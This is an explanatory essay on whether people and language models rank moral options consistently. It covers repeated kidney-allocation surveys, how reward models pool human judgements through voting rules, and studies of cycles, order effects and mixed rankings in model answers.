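When people answer each question only once, researchers can't tell firm disagreement from wavering. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. For each repeated comparison, they measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often. The larger of their two studies had 52 participants and showed each repeated comparison twice per session. Over ten sessions, someone who answered a comparison by coin toss all 20 times would average about 59% stability.

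On average, participants chose their usual patient more than 99% of the time in the three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. In one controversial comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. The answers split 53% to 47%, but the average participant chose their usual patient 86% of the time. The near-even split therefore came mostly from disagreement between participants, and only partly from participants changing their answers.

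Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of different people agreed on 73%. The same-person figure was 89% for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions rather than just one.

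Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers, since they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when a Bradley–Terry model gave the two patients similar scores. That finding is partly circular, because the model also learned from the repeated comparisons, and giving inconsistent answers to a comparison pulls the two patients' scores together.

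Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by leaving out the repeated comparisons when they fitted each person's weights. They still found that people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found harder. The 404 participants, who each completed at least three sessions, changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed it least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

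When one patient is better on almost everything, nearly any set of weights predicts the choice, so the choice reveals little about how a person trades one feature against another. Close comparisons reveal much more, but people's answers to them are the least stable, which makes the weights harder to learn.

Some of the changes in people's answers may be meaningful. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while other people's changes looked random. A simpler rule could result from reflection or from boredom, and the choices alone don't show which. A system should probably follow the later answers if they result from reflection, but not if they result from boredom. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences about kidney allocation repeatedly, so that the results are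 more likely to reflect deeply held views. Repetition should reduce the influence of passing moods, but somebody still has to decide which lasting changes count as improvements.

### What happens when a model pools people

Most reward models combine answers from many people into one set of scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the model can give each option any score and has unlimited comparisons, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by Borda count, the voting rule that William MacAskill proposed for moral theories. Here an option's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

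When the scores fit the data best, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual win rate. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. Real reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and have to generalise to new answers, so their scores follow this order only approximately.

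Suppose 60% of people rank the robot's options A ≻ B ≻ C and 40% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A, the same split as between the two moral theories in the last section.

| Option | Average win rate | Majority contests won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, carry him out | 60% | 2 |
| B, help him upstairs | 70% | 1 |
| C, leave a radio | 20% | 0 |

Bradley–Terry training ranks B first, as the Borda count did for the theories, even though most people prefer A to both alternatives. Critics of the Borda count say it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

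Many developers replace the individual answers to each comparison with the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. A now comes first, so this seemingly routine step changes the robot's choice from helping the man upstairs to using force. Replacing the answers also removes any record of the minority. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 kidney scenarios from McElfresh and colleagues, in which 17% of people's answers went against the majority.

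Near-copies of an option can also change the result. If we add three versions of A that differ only in how the robot holds the man, and people have no preference among the four, A's win rate falls to 54% but B's falls to 52%. A moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind. The risk is greater for chatbots, because a language model may generate many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. The number of paraphrases then affects the scores, even though it has nothing to do with what people value. Further training can turn a small lead in score into a large change in what the chatbot writes.

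Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as the robot's three values did, if equal groups of people rank the options A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. All three options have the same average win rate, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores and predicts an even split on each pair. The scores alone therefore don't distinguish this conflict from indifference between the options.

### Does pooling answer the moral question?

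In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should use the theory of collective decisions to decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it. Baum and Slavkovik reply that pooling people's judgements only shifts the moral question to how the pooling is done. Somebody must still decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to weigh their answers and which voting rule to use. Those decisions affect the outcome and need their own moral justification.

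For example, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, turned people's comparisons of patients into weights for a matching algorithm. They advise against using those weights in a real kidney exchange, partly because their study was limited. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to contribute, but would then have to decide how much a surgeon's answer should count relative to a patient's.

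Even treating everybody equally is a moral choice. Conitzer and colleagues favour anonymity, which means it makes no difference who gave which answer. Baum and Slavkovik point out that identity sometimes matters, because a person's background and experience can shape their moral perspective. They also draw on Sen's condition of liberalism, under which some decisions belong to particular individuals. For example, if someone thinks nudity is wrong, their own phone should perhaps block nude images whatever other users think. Sen proved that no voting rule can always satisfy this condition together with certain other attractive ones.

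Similarly, if the robot's designers survey a thousand people about forced rescues, the man in the flooded house should arguably have more than a thousandth of the say over whether the robot carries him out.

Baum and Slavkovik are right that no voting rule is neutral, as the different results of the Borda and Copeland rules show. But this also supports part of Conitzer and colleagues' case, because a developer who trains a Bradley–Terry model uses something close to a Borda count, knowingly or not, and social choice theory at least makes that choice visible. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge, but they don't reject pooling.

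### Recording more than a choice

Surveys could offer "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equally good". Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, since few people can reliably make the distinction. A panel of experts might be able to make it but wouldn't represent the public.

A survey could avoid the concept of incommensurability by using the small improvement test, which asks people to compare A with B, A+ (a slightly better version of A) with A, and A+ with B. Someone who prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B, is probably not indifferent between A and B, though they may just be unsure. This takes three questions instead of one. For an assistant that only has to know when to defer, the difference between uncertainty and incommensurability may not matter much, since both are reasons to let the person decide.

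Another remedy is to learn a mixture of several rankings instead of one. McElfresh and colleagues tried this with groups, using one model that keeps a separate sub-model for each person and answers each new question by selecting a person at random, and another that combines just two sub-models. They report that mixtures predicted the wider population's answers better than single indecision models did, but their figures don't clearly support this. When people could flip a coin, the best single model did slightly better than either mixture.

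Mixtures may still be useful, because they preserve disagreement that a single score hides. To learn one, though, a developer needs to know which answers came from the same person. Without that information, a population divided equally between firm supporters of A and firm supporters of B produces the same even split of answers as a population that answers at random. The system also still has to choose an action when people disagree. If it selects a person at random and follows their ranking, it will follow a view held by 10% of people in 10% of cases.

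### Should preferences be the target?

Some researchers would aim at something other than preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ordering mixes people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships has the same ordering whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. The ordering also leaves out people's reasons. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits on harmful speech to protect human dignity. Their orderings make this look like a difference in taste, even though each group could respond to the other's argument.

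Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ordering can't determine which choices to exclude, so the correction depends on a moral standard from outside the ordering. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people value, why they value it and how their values support one another. Such a model could record whether the kidney participants who changed their rule had a reason for the change. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

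Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms for its social role instead of with anyone's preferences. Wang replies that these norms can conflict too. A rescuer's role plausibly includes both saving lives and respecting refusals, so the robot could follow its role and still be unable to rank A against B. Wang also thinks developers will keep using preferences because data on people's choices is abundant and the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

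Thick models face the same difficulty. The man's refusal to leave may count for less if he is confused about the danger, and for more if he has thought carefully about the risk. But even after the robot has considered his reasons, protection and consent may still favour different options, and it will need some way to choose between them.

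## Do language models rank moral options consistently?

People's comparisons shape the language models behind chatbots, and users now ask these models moral questions. Researchers have therefore begun to check whether a model's own answers are consistent. They show it many pairs of options, record its choices and look for a ranking that would explain them.

### A test with seven kinds of wrong

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violates one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values people appeal to. The principles are physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one situation, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, the US ambassador jokes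 in Britain about how stupid Americans are, which violates loyalty.

Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of situations, from the most to the least serious, and showed every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 answers for each model, or 60 sets in all. They told the models to answer only "1" or "2", and recorded the probability each model assigned to each number as the first token (piece of text) of its answer.

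A set passes the weak test if its options can be ranked so that the higher-ranked option in every pair gets at least 50% of the probability. It passes the decisive test if that figure is at least 90%. It passes the mixture test if the model could be drawing a complete ranking at random for each answer, with each ranking having a fixed probability of being drawn.

| Model | Weak ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
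| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

These answers are far from random. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices are free of cycles, so a model choosing at random would pass the weak test about 0.24% of the time. A single cycle is enough to fail a set. The paper lists the cycles in the 24 failing sets, and 15 of those sets have just one. In total, 39 of the 2,100 triples of principles form a cycle, just under 2%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

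A model can fail the mixture test even when its choices look consistent. Suppose it picks x over y 99% of the time and y over z 99% of the time. At least 98% of the rankings in the mixture must then put x above z, so the model should pick x over z at least that often. If it does so only 90% of the time, it fails the mixture test but passes the decisive one. Llama 4's only decisive set failed the mixture test.

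The order in which a question lists two situations has no moral significance, but reversing it changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases (five models with six blocks each). Some changes were small, such as sanctity and authority swapping fifth and sixth place in GPT-5.2's first block. Others were drastic. Grok judged deliberately running over a squirrel worse than sponsoring a bake sale for your husband's rival team when the situations were listed in one order, but judged the bake sale worse when they were reversed. Even among the four unchanged cases, two had the same cycle in both orders.

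A model can also pass a transitivity test without making any moral judgement. If every question lists its two principles alphabetically, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly consistent ranking in alphabetical order. Listing them in the opposite order reverses the ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

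### How averaging creates a tidy ranking

Studies of AI morality often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, every model except Llama 4 passed the weak test and the mixture test. This included Gemini, which had not passed the mixture test in any of its 12 sets. The four models that passed all ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study.

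For example, suppose that with one order a model always picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and with the other order it always picks the opposite. Both sets of answers are cycles, so neither fits a mixture of rankings. But the answers average to 50% on every pair, as they would for a model that picks at random from all possible rankings. Averaging opposite answers pulls the probabilities towards 50%, where the mixture test is easy to pass. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds pass it.

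The averaged rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok do not match any of those models' individual sets. The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but that model's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders can be a sensible way to cancel a bias towards one position. Averaging over the six blocks is harder to justify, because they contain different situations and a ranking of principles may reasonably change with the situation. The averaged ranking may also partly reflect the choice of examples, since human raters had judged the physical-care example worse than the loyalty example in every block. The average also may not predict the answer someone gets when they ask a question once, in one wording and one order.

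### One noisy ranking or several?

The usual explanation for inconsistent answers is that a model has one ranking and applies it with random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For every pair from a list of 50 characters in the Moral Machine survey, the models chose which one a self-driving car should sacrifice. They also compared jokes, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. The researchers varied the wording, presented each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

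If a model has a consistent ranking and makes only random errors, it should make fewer errors when two options are further apart in that ranking. A model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should therefore pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models fell short of this. They fitted a single noisy ranking to each model's answers, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. Large shortfalls remained when the wording and order were fixed, so a bias towards one position doesn't explain them. In all seven models, the real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones by more for moral choices than for comparisons of city populations.

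Some of the answers form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, each with some chance of a random pick, and calculated an effective number of rankings. The effective number is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the answers, and 2 if two rankings account for half the answers each.

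| Source of answers | Moral Machine | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (unreliable fit) | 3.03 |
| People | 2.57 | Not applicable |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rankings in the human answers reflect recognisable moral views. The most common ranking, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first, while Gemma 3's two main rankings resemble neither.

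But several rankings don't have to mean several sets of values. Cities have one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed more than two rankings for them. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is confusion about a fact. The higher counts of rankings are also less precise, because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but struggled with five.

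Gemma 4 is harder for the theory to explain. The model's moral answers were too inconsistent to fit a single noisy ranking, but the mixture method found only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different comparisons may be linked, which could explain the inconsistency.

Mixtures usually matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking at predicting choices on held-out pairs. This is compatible with 47 of the 60 sets failing the earlier mixture test, because that test requires a near-exact fit, whereas the mixtures of Chawla and colleagues only have to predict well. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, which are easier to describe as a mixture.

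### Why one utility function can still fit well

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. A single utility function predicted the choices increasingly well as models got larger, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average.

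Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies measure consistency. GPT-5.2's two cycles in the test of moral principles are about 0.5% of its triples, so by Mazeika and colleagues' measure it does as well as their largest models. But a model fails Wasson and colleagues' test if it has even one cycle, and 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so a cycle rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles.

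The options differ too. An asteroid strike is easy to rank against a free kayak, but situations of similar seriousness are harder to rank. Similarly, in the newer study, Zhou and Ackerman predicted 98.6% of choices about saving people of different religions, where the numbers saved ranged from 1 to 1,000, but only 92.1% of choices between policies.

Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders of the options. If a model always picks "A", whichever outcome has that label, they record a 50/50 split and interpret it as indifference. Their evidence is that utility functions fit much better after this averaging. The interpretation makes sense for a kayak and an equally attractive gift, but less so for the squirrel and the bake sale, where a judge who paid attention to the content should not be indifferent.

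Finally, their model allows more kinds of noise than the test by Chawla and colleagues rules out. It gives each option x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose x, y and z have averages of 2, 1 and −1 and variances of 99, 1 and 1. The model then picks x over y 54% of the time, y over z 92% of the time and x over z only 62% of the time. One ranking of average utilities produces this shortfall because x's utility varies so much. The test by Chawla and colleagues assumes the same noise for every option, so it doesn't exclude this explanation. Unequal noise can't explain a true cycle like GPT-OSS's, however, because an option with a higher average always wins more than half the time.

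Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. The seven open-weight models have 7 to 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues would expect models of that size to be less consistent than the largest ones.

A model can rank moral options consistently and still rank them badly. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A consistent ranking also may not influence what a model does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to try harder produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore describe how models answer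 choice questions, and showing that they guide other behaviour requires separate evidence.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Models can be too consistent on questions where people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues put their 14 kidney scenarios to eight models, 60 times each. People had gone against the majority in 17% of their answers, but the corresponding figure for the models ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' percentages seem to count departures from each model's own most common answer, since some models regularly disagreed with the human majority. Claude, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependants.

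Unsurprisingly, a crowd varies more than one model. The repeated kidney surveys showed that a single person is fairly consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison matters because a hospital might consult one model about thousands of patients. Its answers would then fall on the same side of a moral disagreement almost every time.

Some models also used rigid rankings. In another experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the other features. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker. People usually put age first, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. The models' rankings are complete and transitive, but they have the usual drawback of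 strict priority, which is that lower-ranked features can never outweigh a difference in the top one.

The models rarely chose to flip a coin, which people had done in about 30% of their answers. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin-flip option with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. Indecision remained rare, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

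They then fine-tuned four smaller open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models' accuracy in predicting held-back decisions between two patients rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. With the coin flip as a third answer, accuracy rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. The best fine-tuned model did about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same data.

Fine-tuning also made the models indecisive, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person whose answer the model had to predict. Still, matching how often people are undecided is easier than learning which choices they find hard.

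### Do reasoning and freer answers help?

Most of these studies force the model to choose, which can make an incomplete ranking look circular. Suppose a model ranks carrying the man out of the flooded house with a helmet (A+) above carrying him out without one (A), but doesn't rank either against helping him upstairs (B). If it has to choose and happens to pick B over A+ and A over B, its answers form a cycle. The test can't distinguish these answers from those of a model whose moral preferences are circular.

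Reading only the first token also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off for this reason, and had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models because token probabilities aren't available for them. First-token answers can still be consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1 for economic choices made in a single token. But DeepSeek-R1 and the other reasoning models that Chawla and colleagues tested were inconsistent even though they reasoned before answering.

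Order effects vary between tests as well. *ABHBench* (2026), which places mostly older models in scenarios where they have to act, found no significant order effects in most models. The exceptions were two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, which showed effects in 9.6% and 8.9% of scenarios. Models were also more stable on moral choices than on other choices.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The 1.35 million trials varied whether the question asked about approval or opposition, which answer came first and how the answers were labelled. Every configuration showed some bias from the form of the question. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.91, mostly because it leaned towards the word "no". Reasoning reduced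 this by 0.70. With maximum reasoning, Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind.

Some biases are harder to detect. GPT-5.6-Luna gave nearly consistent answers when Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose", but it strongly tended to give the affirmative verdict, whatever words or labels expressed it. More reasoning roughly halved this bias, from 0.42 to 0.22. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model rated the two actions similarly, and they disappeared where it clearly favoured one. This somewhat supports the idea that order effects often reflect near-indifference.

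Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the answers. The models committed to one action in 97.5% of their answers, and two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of them. The answers also matched the models' numerical ratings of the same actions well, typically with a correlation of 0.87. So a model can have a fairly stable view of a dilemma even when its yes-or-no answers are unreliable. Huang didn't test whether such views form a transitive ranking, and developers have since released newer models. Repeating the test of the seven principles with free-text answers and reasoning switched on would show how many of the cycles come from the format.
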